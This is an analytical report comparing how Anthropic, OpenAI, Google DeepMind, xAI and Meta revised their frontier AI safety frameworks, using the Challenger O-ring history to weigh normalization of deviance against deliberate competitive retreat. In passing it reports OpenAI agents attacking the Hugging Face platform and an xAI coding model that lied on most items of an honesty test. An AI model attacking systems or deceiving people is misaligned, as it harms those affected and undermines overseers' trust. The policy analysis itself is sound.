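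The question had been close for months. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR added that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not. With the figure so close to the threshold, small differences in wording can change the answer, and Anthropic had revised the wording a week before the date that the report covers.

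Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. However, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote on 5 November that a report on where the company stood against its policy would follow in the coming weeks.

Since then Anthropic has taken on some stricter measures outside the policy. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that the company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and is testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called the company's voluntary actions first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". If Anthropic dropped these measures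 before writing them into the policy, the policy's changelog would not show it. But Anthropic has also promised that each Risk Report will cover noteworthy changes from the safeguards described in the previous one, so a reversal could appear there.

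## Revisions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and changes left out of the changelogs

Anthropic's changelogs have gaps, but outsiders can use them as a starting point. OpenAI also published a changelog when it rewrote its framework in 2025. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks that year without publishing one, and the main evidence of what they changed is a comparison by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. There is even less evidence about Meta.

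### OpenAI's safety baselines of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a scale from low to critical for each of four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would rate each model first without safeguards and then with them. It could release a model only if the risk with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

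OpenAI also committed to testing versions of its models that had no safeguards and were fine-tuned (trained further) for misuse, to estimate what a determined misuser could get out of them. It would repeat the tests whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled. Independent auditors would check the results, the company would hold safety drills at least once a year, and a dedicated workstream would look for catastrophic risks that nobody had listed yet. OpenAI labelled the document a beta version and described its thresholds as speculative, so readers had reason to expect changes.

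### What version 2 changed

OpenAI released version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for safeguards. The new text is stricter in some places and looser in more.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Remaining risk must be medium or lower | A "High" model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Vaguer |
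| Further development | Remaining risk must be high or lower | A "Critical" model needs safeguards during development, which halts until OpenAI has specified them | Similar |
| Biological threshold, Critical | Includes a model that lets anyone create a known threat | Leaves that case out | Weaker |
| Cyber threshold, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws across all software projects | Does so in many hardened, critical systems | Stronger |
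| AI research threshold, Critical | Fully autonomous research, such as finding a way to double compute efficiency | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for months | Weaker |
| Fine-tuned test versions | For each kind of misuse | Depends on the access OpenAI expects users to have | Weaker |
| Timing of tests | Before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it | Weaker |
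| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | Narrower |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons, self-replication | Tracked | "Research categories", without thresholds | Weaker |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside evaluation if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and it is feasible | Weaker |
| Evidence on safeguards | No set format | A report matching each route to harm with safeguards and evidence that they work | Stronger |
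| Competitors' conduct | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards under three conditions | Weaker |

Fortune (2025) prominently reported that OpenAI had dropped its medium ceiling. In its change log, OpenAI said it was removing the terms "low" and "medium" because those levels "were not operationally involved" in its work. That is an odd reason, since medium had been the highest level at which the company could release a model. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because both versions let OpenAI release a model with dangerous underlying abilities if the safeguards are good enough. But the 2023 version defined the level to which safeguards had to reduce the risk. For cyberattacks, medium meant a model that speeds up skilled operators without finding valuable exploits by itself. In 2025 OpenAI replaced that standard with its own judgement of whether the remaining risk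 is small enough.

OpenAI gave fuller reasons for removing persuasion. It wrote that persuasion risks do not fit its definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that it would handle them through usage policies and misuse investigations. This reasoning works for the lower levels of the old scale, where a model writes about as persuasively as a newspaper columnist. It is harder to accept for the critical level, which OpenAI had defined as the power to make almost anyone act against their own interests and had called a weapon for controlling nation-states. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new laws. The framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, a related risk.

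The change to fine-tuned testing matters because a test cannot show that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI accepts this in version 2, where it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Testing a fine-tuned version brings that lower bound closer to what a skilled misuser could achieve. Under version 2, OpenAI matches its testing effort to the access it expects users to have, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what it would do before releasing a model's weights. This is sensible for ordinary customers, who cannot retrain a model that they reach only through OpenAI's servers, but it does not cover someone who steals the weights.

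Critics have reported that OpenAI left this change to its tests out of its change log. Consistent with this, the log's entries on thresholds and tracked categories do not mention it. Readers of those entries would learn that OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, but they would have to compare the old and new sections on evaluation to see that the tests had changed.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

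The new competitor clause applies if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of risk if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The condition on overall risk is easier to meet than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous model, a second release may add little to the danger. The promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival is firmer, but it ties OpenAI's standard to whichever careless developer triggered the clause.

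The public acknowledgement covers only decisions made under this clause. Elsewhere in version 2, OpenAI lists the baseline risk from other companies' models among the factors its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, considers when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's conduct could therefore influence a release without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything.

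### What version 2 obliges OpenAI to do

Version 2 contains firm promises, but most of its detailed requirements concern procedure. Staff run automated tests and compile the results. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and, if it has, whether the safeguards are adequate. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Stelling and colleagues quote the passage that makes leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". The company could follow every step and still release a model that its own advisers had recommended holding back.

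The appendix on security has a similar weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comparison of the two versions, found that the appendix consists mostly of general principles, such as using multi-factor authentication and giving staff only the access they need. Outsiders cannot easily judge a company's security from such principles.

A dispute in February 2026 showed that the wording can be read in different ways. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. For that level, version 2 calls for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, before large-scale use inside the company. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard.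 OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and read the requirement as applying only to models that can also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test.

Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. The text gives OpenAI some support because its description of the danger mentions long-range autonomy, but the list of required safeguards beside it does not make long-range autonomy a condition. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such disagreements before a model is released.

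### The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026

Version 2 is clearest about Critical models. OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had also recently found that its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The company wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, and it promised to "evolve" the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, but its link to the framework still led to the April 2025 announcement.

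The August post described changes that OpenAI had already made, and nearly all of them were stricter:

- It had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.
- It required stronger isolation from the internet for risky work, with the strictest rules for Astra and for models specialised in cybersecurity.
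- It extended automated monitoring to all training and testing with tools for its most capable models. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false, they should pause the activity.

Some training of Astra continued under the new rules. Whether this complied with the promise to halt depends on whether those rules count as the Critical standard that version 2 called for, and OpenAI again decides that. In November, OpenAI described its safeguards during research, internal use and release in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but version 2 appears to be the latest full text of the framework. OpenAI is therefore in a similar position to Anthropic, which also adopted stricter measures in 2026 before writing them into its policy.

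### How a study of twelve developers scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. The researchers used a checklist for each criterion and scored it from 0 per cent, if the framework did not mention it, to 100 per cent. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

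The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, Meta with 21, Google DeepMind with 20 and xAI with 16. The Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, with 8. Stelling and colleagues think that low scores may be natural in such a young field, because their benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. They calculated that a company which copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51 per cent, so the choice of benchmark only partly explains the low scores.

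These figures are judgements, and small differences between companies mean little. The paper's table gives OpenAI 35 per cent for governance while its discussion gives 39, and several other companies' scores also differ between the two. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The method is better suited to tracking changes in one company's text than to comparing companies, because the criteria stay fixed. Discretionary wording lowers the score, so a framework loses points when "will" is replaced with "may".

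### Google DeepMind's version 3.0

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. The researchers also scored the new versions and listed the changes that had lowered the results. The table shows the changes Google DeepMind made between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons threshold | Named scientific protocols with military uses and self-replicating agents | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
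| Cyber threshold | Two levels with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| AI research threshold | Substantially faster progress, for example twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 | Substantially faster than "historical rates" |
| Monitoring after release | Listed its sources, such as misuse incidents and continued testing | Monitoring in general terms |
| Safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) | Google DeepMind will update them | It may update them if monitoring makes this necessary |
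| Competitors | No provision | May weigh the risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding on release |
| Oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

The new wording for AI research no longer includes a number, which could allow the threshold to shift. Suppose that progress in 2025 ran at one and a half times the average rate of 2020 to 2024, and in 2026 at twice that average. By the example in version 2.0, the model responsible would have reached the threshold. Under version 3.0, someone could count 2025 as part of the historical record, find that progress in 2026 was only a third faster, and conclude that the acceleration was not substantial. Each year of faster progress would then raise the baseline for the next, moving what Rasmussen called the perceived boundary.

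It is less clear that other changes weakened the framework. A realistic scenario may be a better guide to danger than a list of protocols, and the old text was not always specific either. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, quotes passages from the February 2025 version that already left approval of safety cases to "the appropriate corporate governance body". Google DeepMind also covered more kinds of risk than any other developer in the study. The list of changes includes only those that lowered a score, and it shows which scores fell but not by how much, so we cannot tell from it whether version 3.0 was weaker overall.

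### xAI's draft and final texts

xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a fuller version in August. In the draft, the company committed itself to letting outside experts test its safeguards. In the August text, it wrote only that it "may" give such experts, or government agencies, unredacted versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately became a statement that xAI might do so.

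The August text also dropped the draft's capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, scored above those thresholds on cybersecurity tests. Because the thresholds were gone, that result had no consequence under the final text. The timing does not show that xAI removed them because of Grok 4's scores, but the company gave no reason that would rule this out.

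xAI could fairly reply that a draft is not a commitment. Gallagher describes the February text as consisting largely of placeholders, and on that view the August version was the company's first real framework. It did contain at least one clear limit, which barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had scored 71.9 per cent. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher disagrees, because a model that carries out tasks by itself arguably poses more risk of escaping human control than one that only answers questions.

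### Weaker text and weaker practice

Stelling and colleagues scored only published frameworks. They caution that a company might simplify its public text while strengthening what it does internally, or might have learned that an earlier commitment was badly designed. A company's practice can also fall short of its published framework. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers report test results, although its framework promised to share such results.

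Their main complaint is therefore that the companies did not explain the changes. Without a change log or stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a correction from a retreat, and without independent audits they cannot check what the companies do in practice. They contrast both companies with Anthropic, which published a long explanation when it removed its pause commitment.

### Meta and the July 2026 AI Safety Index

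The broadest claim about relaxation comes from the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the July 2026 edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

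Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, along with a survey that five of the companies completed, including all four accused of weakening their pause commitments. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth.

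The institute has long pressed for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios noted that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights. The reviewers' views are a reason to check their finding against the texts, and how well it holds up varies by company. The finding is right about Anthropic, which ended its unconditional promise to pause. For OpenAI, "weakened" is defensible but "eliminated" would be wrong, because version 2 dropped the medium ceiling on release and kept a rule to halt development at the Critical level. Google DeepMind's new provision on competitors' models also suggests a weakening.

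The case against Meta is the hardest to assess because Axios reported the reviewers' verdict but not which wording they meant. In any case, the threshold in Meta's February 2025 framework applied only to a model that would "uniquely" make a catastrophic scenario possible, as Stelling and colleagues point out. If a rival's model could already do the same, Meta would have no duty to stop.

A promise to pause also depends on whether the company can afford to keep it. Collman and colleagues compared five frameworks in 2025 and found that only Anthropic had ever promised to manage its finances to survive a pause in training. Anthropic had left that promise out of its revised policy.

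### Thresholds that move with competitors

By the end of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all had provisions that made their precautions depend partly on other developers. Stelling and colleagues warn that when one company lowers its standards, it also lowers the baseline the others measure themselves against. They also report the counterargument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards.

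Under provisions like these, each company's safe limit depends on what the others have done, as in Rasmussen's layered defences. AI developers can read one another's frameworks, but they have little reliable information about the safeguards their rivals actually use. A company that wants to match a competitor's level of caution therefore has to estimate it, and a mistaken estimate could lead several companies to relax their safeguards in response to a danger that one of them only appeared to have created.

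OpenAI's conditions limit this effect, since it has to confirm rigorously that a rival has released such a model and then stay more protective than that rival. But the conditions still allow a gradual decline. If one careless developer keeps lowering its safeguards, OpenAI's minimum falls too, even if OpenAI remains slightly safer than that developer.

### How the companies disclosed their changes

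The relaxations fall into three groups according to what the company told the public.

| Disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Announced and explained | OpenAI's removal of persuasion, its downgrading of nuclear and radiological risks, and its deletion of the medium level; Anthropic's end to the unilateral pause |
| Announced without a reason | OpenAI's new definitions of the Critical thresholds for biology and AI research |
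| Found only by outsiders | Google DeepMind's competitor provision and less specific thresholds; xAI's removal of outside testing and numerical thresholds; OpenAI's reduced fine-tuned testing, if critics are right about the change log |

A stated reason for a change can be useful even if it is unconvincing. OpenAI's reason for deleting the medium level conflicts with its own earlier text, and readers can discover this because the company stated the reason. In the second group, OpenAI disclosed in the change log that it had redefined its thresholds, but did not explain why a model that lets anyone create a known biological threat no longer counted as Critical. Readers therefore know what to ask, but cannot judge whether OpenAI had good evidence for the change.

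The third group best fits the popular idea of unnoticed drift, though only from the public's point of view. Someone at Google DeepMind chose to replace "will" with "may", and the company's reviewers presumably read the new draft. The public could have missed the change if SaferAI had not compared the versions. Staff could also have missed the combined effect of seven edits, since each may look like tidying even if together they make the document much less specific. Neither company published an account of that combined effect.

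Two relaxations fall outside all three groups because the companies reinterpreted their rules without rewriting them. OpenAI did this with its rule on misalignment safeguards, and xAI did it by exempting a coding model from its limit on lying. Gallagher's organisation, The Midas Project, could identify both only by comparing each company's framework with what the company reported about a particular model.

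## The case that announced relaxations are normalization of deviance

Anthropic and OpenAI announced several of their largest relaxations. The case for calling these normalization of deviance is that the theory never depended on secrecy, since people can document every step without noticing that their judgement is getting worse. On this view, publishing a revision protects nobody, and it may make things worse by turning an earlier exception into the rule and giving companies a reason to cite for the next revision.

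NASA's own paperwork on the O-rings is the best evidence that this can happen. Vaughan's test for misconduct was whether rules had been violated, and she found formal compliance in the paperwork instead, according to a passage of hers quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

### The O-ring paper trail

Engineers knew before the shuttle first flew that its booster joints had a weakness. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each booster in segments and put two O-rings in every joint, so that the second could hold if the first failed. In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened slightly under load, although Thiokol had predicted that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He then wrote two memos, which a branch chief signed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger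 Accident found no reply to either.

| Date | What engineers learned | What managers put on paper |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inch, where the designers had expected no damage | Nothing in the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 to March 1983 | The second ring might not seal once the joint bent under pressure | A new classification for the joint, as having no reliable backup, and a waiver of the rule that required one |
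| February to March 1984 | Primary rings had eroded in two joints on one flight | A problem report, with the finding that this was "not a constraint to future launches" |
| January to February 1985 | Hot gas had got past a primary ring between booster segments for the first time, on the coldest launch so far | "Accept risk" |
| June to July 1985 | A primary ring at the nozzle had never sealed, and the second ring had eroded too | A launch constraint, which the booster manager waived for six flights in a row |
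| December 1985 to January 1986 | The damage was continuing and Thiokol had no fix | A request from Thiokol to close the problem, and an entry on 23 January that it was closed |

The common summary that NASA observed, analysed, recorded and accepted the damage is mostly right, but the records had gaps. Nobody entered the first erosion in Marshall's tracking system, and the commission found that the readiness papers for Challenger's last flight, which were several inches thick, never mentioned the O-ring problem. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, attributed the January entry to staff closing the problem by mistake.

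The analysis was also weaker than it looked. In 1984 Thiokol calculated that hot gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inch, and laboratory tests showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inch missing. The margin was about 5 per cent, and the calculation assumed that the ring had sealed. The nozzle ring that never sealed lost 0.171 inch. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that this failure should have cast doubt on the analysis of the other joints too. Marshall and Thiokol had instead blamed a leak test run at too low a pressure, and raised the pressure.

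That remedy had a drawback they knew about. The leak test could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings, letting hot gas through. This documented safety check was making O-ring damage more common. As the test pressure at the nozzle went up in two stages, the share of flights with O-ring damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent.

What matters most for AI policy is that each acceptance became the basis for the next. In February 1985 Thiokol produced a detailed analysis that named low temperature as a concern. By NASA's top-level review, the analysis had been reduced to one chart that did not mention temperature. The chart described the risk as acceptable because the rings' exposure to hot gas was brief and the joint had a backup, and it cited the 1984 review as its authority. Yet NASA had officially stopped relying on that backup two years earlier. A member of the commission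 later suggested to Mulloy that the amount of erosion accepted for flight had risen as more erosion was observed, and Mulloy agreed.

The launch constraint followed the same course. Under Marshall's written definition, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had fixed the problem or had good grounds to conclude that it would not occur on the flight. Mulloy testified that before each flight he considered whether the latest damage was within their experience. Nobody had rewritten the definition, but in practice managers now asked whether the damage had happened before instead of whether it would happen on the next flight.

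Mulloy had the authority to waive the launch constraint, but NASA also required Marshall to report such constraints to the next level of management, and Marshall did not report this one. The claim that everyone followed the rules is therefore a little too strong, though it's close enough for the argument, because nobody needed to hide the erosion to keep flying.

### What people at NASA saw and what they missed

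The record makes it possible to ask who noticed each of the four things that can go unnoticed when an organisation drifts.

| What can go unnoticed | Who saw it | Who missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule changed | The managers who signed the 1983 waiver, and Mulloy, who imposed and waived the launch constraint | Senior launch managers, who did not know of the constraint |
| The margin shrank | Ray at Marshall, and Roger Boisjoly and Robert Ebeling at Thiokol | Project managers, who believed that there was ample margin |
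| How far many small steps add up | The staff who listed every case of erosion for NASA headquarters in August 1985 | The managers who concluded from that list that it was safe to fly |
| The new practice departs from the old standard | Ebeling, who thought that O-rings should never meet such heat | Reviewers who compared new damage only with earlier damage |

Knowing that a rule had changed did very little good. Michael Weeks, the headquarters official who approved the 1983 waiver, knew exactly which requirement he was setting aside but was wrong about the danger. He told the commission that people in the programme considered the boosters "one of the least worrisome things" they had.

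The missed total could also have been found without new data. On the night before the launch, managers looked at the temperatures of the flights that had O-ring damage and saw no pattern, but they left out the flights without damage. All four flights at 63 degrees Fahrenheit or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. Challenger's joints were at about 31 degrees. Each flight had its own review and paperwork, and the danger was visible only to someone who put them all together.

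Some people did see the margin shrinking. Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in July 1985 of "a catastrophe of the highest order", and Ebeling came to believe that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. Ebeling told the commission that he had said so, but "not to the right people".

### Barkett and colleagues on AI companies

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply this history to the companies that build the most capable AI models. They also draw on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and they identify four mechanisms that lead organisations to accept growing risk:

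- **Production pressure** shifts the burden of proof. People who urge caution have to show that going ahead is dangerous, when others should have to show that it is safe.
- **False assurance from prior success** leads people to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Each AI model that a company releases without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next.
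- **Structural secrecy**, a term they take from Vaughan, keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. They point to safety researchers who left AI companies and said publicly that products had come first.
- **Erosion of independent oversight** leaves companies to check themselves, as AI developers largely do.

In the Boeing case, unlike Challenger, a regulator took part. The crashes began with MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing gave the software more authority during development, and an assessment found each change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, whose managers overruled their own engineers' objections. Official approval of each step gave no protection, because the people who approved it had come to share the manufacturer's view.

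Barkett and colleagues conclude that normalization "operates through rule-following rather than rule-breaking", so more rules and compliance work are unlikely to stop it. They recommend safety staff who can halt a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship, and fresh evidence of safety for each new generation of models. NASA's experience is a warning about the first recommendation, since the commission noted that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the conference call about the cold on the night before the launch.

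They do not examine any company's revisions in detail, but one AI case closely matches their first mechanism. GovAI pointed out that, since version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a lack of information about competitors has left the weaker protections in place. Similarly, NASA went ahead with the launch when Thiokol's engineers could not prove that cold would make the joint fail.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. Barkett and colleagues claim that the mechanisms appeared separately in the historical cases but appear together in AI, yet their own account of Challenger includes at least two. They chose the accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often these pressures end in failure.

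### The wider evidence for normalization

As evidence beyond their three accidents, Barkett and colleagues cite *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023). The reviewers searched four academic databases, found 147 papers, and kept 33 that applied Vaughan's idea, or the related idea of risk normalization, to safety in high-risk industries. Fourteen of the 33 concerned healthcare, and the rest covered fields such as oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, rail and firefighting.

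The reviewers used these papers to model a cycle much like the one Vaughan found, in which each harmless departure from a standard makes the original standard look overcautious. Pressure from managers, poorly designed procedures and a weak response to near misses keep the cycle going. Some of the papers also support Rasmussen's view that people use up the benefit of a new safeguard, in these cases by skipping older precautions.

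Barkett and colleagues overstate the review when they describe it as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector examined. The reviewers kept only papers that already used the concept, so it was bound to turn up in every sector. Even so, risk normalization, in which people lose their sense of danger, appeared in only 16 of the 33 papers, including eight of the nine on energy and process industries but only three of the 14 on healthcare. Sedlar and colleagues acknowledge that one person coded all the papers, nobody scored their quality, most of the papers relied on secondary data, and the model is untested.

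The review is also hard to apply to safety frameworks because most of its examples are shortcuts around a written procedure that stays the same, such as clinicians who disconnect a patient's monitors early or firefighters who skip safety checks. AI developers have mostly changed the procedure itself. The closer parallel appears in the review as background. Foam had come off the shuttle's fuel tank on at least 30 missions, and NASA downgraded the problem from an in-flight anomaly to an "action item" a few months before foam destroyed Columbia.

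Dekker's history of the MD-80 jackscrew is another close parallel, since the regulator agreed to the longer intervals between wear tests and, by his account, nobody broke a rule. The evidence that organisations can normalize danger through official revisions comes mainly from the two shuttle losses, the Alaska Airlines crash and the 737 MAX. These cases show that a documented, approved change can be part of a gradual drift towards disaster, but not how likely any particular change is to be part of one.

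### Two of Anthropic's revisions

In 2024, Anthropic responded to its late evaluations by lengthening the testing interval from three months to six, which looks a lot like the O-ring sequence. The company found that it had departed from its own standard, judged the risk minimal, and changed the standard so that the same delay would no longer violate it. It published both the departure and the rule change.

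The effect on later reviews could go unnoticed. If Anthropic finished a future evaluation a week after the six-month limit, a compliance review would record it as one week late, although it would be more than three months late under the original rule.

But the reasons were different. NASA's managers were reassured by flights that had survived, while Anthropic argued that frequent deadlines had led to hurried tests, a reason that would have held even if something had gone wrong. Anthropic's change was also a single step, and Vaughan's process requires a series of them.

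The second revision is the May 2025 footnote, which exempted some insiders from the ASL-3 security standard days before Anthropic first applied it. There had been no run of uneventful use to make anyone complacent, so the exemption does not fit the usual form of normalization. It is more like the 1983 waiver, which Weeks approved less than a week before a launch. Two other NASA officials said the waiver's purpose was to let the flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this. Both organisations gave technical reasons for setting a requirement aside just before they would have had to meet it.

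The redline of the footnote can't show whether a skilled employee could steal a model's weights, which is the safety margin in question. Outsiders who doubt Anthropic's reasoning about insiders have no test data to argue over, while the people at NASA who doubted the backup seal at least had some.

### How ten small changes add up

A series of public changes can remove a lot of protection even when each one is modest. Suppose a developer announces ten changes, each removing 10 per cent of the remaining margin. After the tenth, about 35 per cent of the original margin (0.9¹⁰) is left. A reader who compares each version only with the one before sees a 10 per cent loss every time, and would have to compare the last version with the first to see that nearly two thirds of the margin has gone.

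The developer may also have misjudged where danger begins. Suppose it believes its margin is 100 units when the real figure is 60. The first eight changes use about 57 units, and the ninth, no larger than those before it, brings the total to 61. The developer has now crossed the real boundary but believes it has 39 units left.

This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured an AI company's margin, and real policies also get stricter. If four of the ten changes had instead widened the remaining margin by 10 per cent each, about 78 per cent of the original would be left. Anthropic has strengthened parts of its policy alongside the relaxations, for example by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over external review. Counting only the relaxations therefore exaggerates the loss.

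### Objections from outside and reasons that cite rivals

One point against this interpretation is that outsiders objected to the changes, often quickly. Fortune prominently reported the loss of OpenAI's medium ceiling, and readers who found Anthropic's new AI research threshold ambiguous got it reworded within five weeks. Nothing like this happened with the O-rings. John Young, then head of the astronaut office, called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

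Defenders of the normalization view can reply that it concerns the people inside an organisation, who may stay calm while outsiders are alarmed. Engineers had objected to the O-ring design since 1977, but nobody had to answer them. Barkett and colleagues want companies to respond to safety objections in writing and to pass them up a separate chain of command. Critics of AI developers are in some ways worse placed than Ray was, since they have neither the test results nor a part in the approval process. Still, this reply shows only that objections might fail to prevent normalization, not that normalization is happening.

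The other feature is the kind of reason developers give. In Vaughan's account, people continue because they have come to believe the risk is acceptable. Anthropic cited its rivals' conduct as its reason for ending the unilateral pause, and it still recommends most of the stricter standards to the whole industry. It would have little reason to recommend standards it had come to regard as excessive. Its reasoning looks more like a conscious trade-off, which is closer to the "amoral calculator" account that Vaughan rejected for NASA.

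This is a serious objection to treating the end of the pause commitment as normalization, but it doesn't apply to every relaxation. Anthropic defended the insider footnote by arguing that few employees could steal a model. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. In these cases the developers argued, as NASA's managers did, that the risk was small or that the rule was a poor fit.

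A decision to relax safeguards because of a rival can also turn into a judgement about risk. Under OpenAI's competitor clause, a decision prompted by a rival's conduct ends with a finding that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Later staff may rely on that finding without knowing the circumstances that led to it. NASA's reviewers lost sight of the original expectation of no erosion in much the same way. That this happens at AI companies is a conjecture, and testing it would require records of how their staff discuss these decisions.

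The case is also weaker because there may be no sound standard to deviate from. NASA's designers had a clear expectation that hot gas would not touch the rings. But OpenAI called its 2023 thresholds speculative, and Anthropic decided that the science could not support its fixed testing buffer. Barkett and colleagues consider this situation dangerous, because without a mature standard, whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. But the lack of a standard also makes it hard to show that a given change is deviance rather than the correction of an early guess.

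They accept much of this. They write that the revision histories of safety frameworks and the departures of safety researchers are consistent with normalization but "also consistent with organizations learning and adapting under difficult conditions". They add that the AI safety community is much more aware of the danger than NASA or Boeing was, and that their claim that awareness is not enough is easier to assert than to verify. In their view, full evidence exists only after a disaster. Until then the theory is hard to refute, because they would expect a company to see no drift in its own conduct whether or not it was drifting. The only partial test they offer before a disaster is to compare the revisions with new safety information and with competitors' moves.

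## The case that they are deliberate retreats under competition

People at AI companies may have understood their safety commitments, weighed the disadvantages of keeping them, and deliberately withdrawn the ones they found too burdensome. This is a simpler explanation than the normalization view, which holds that they have misjudged how much risk they are accepting. The best example of deliberate withdrawal is the end of Anthropic's pause commitment, because the company named competition as a reason and even its harshest critics treat the decision as a choice. Those critics dispute whether Anthropic was free to make that choice after what it had promised.

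### Anthropic's argument about its rivals

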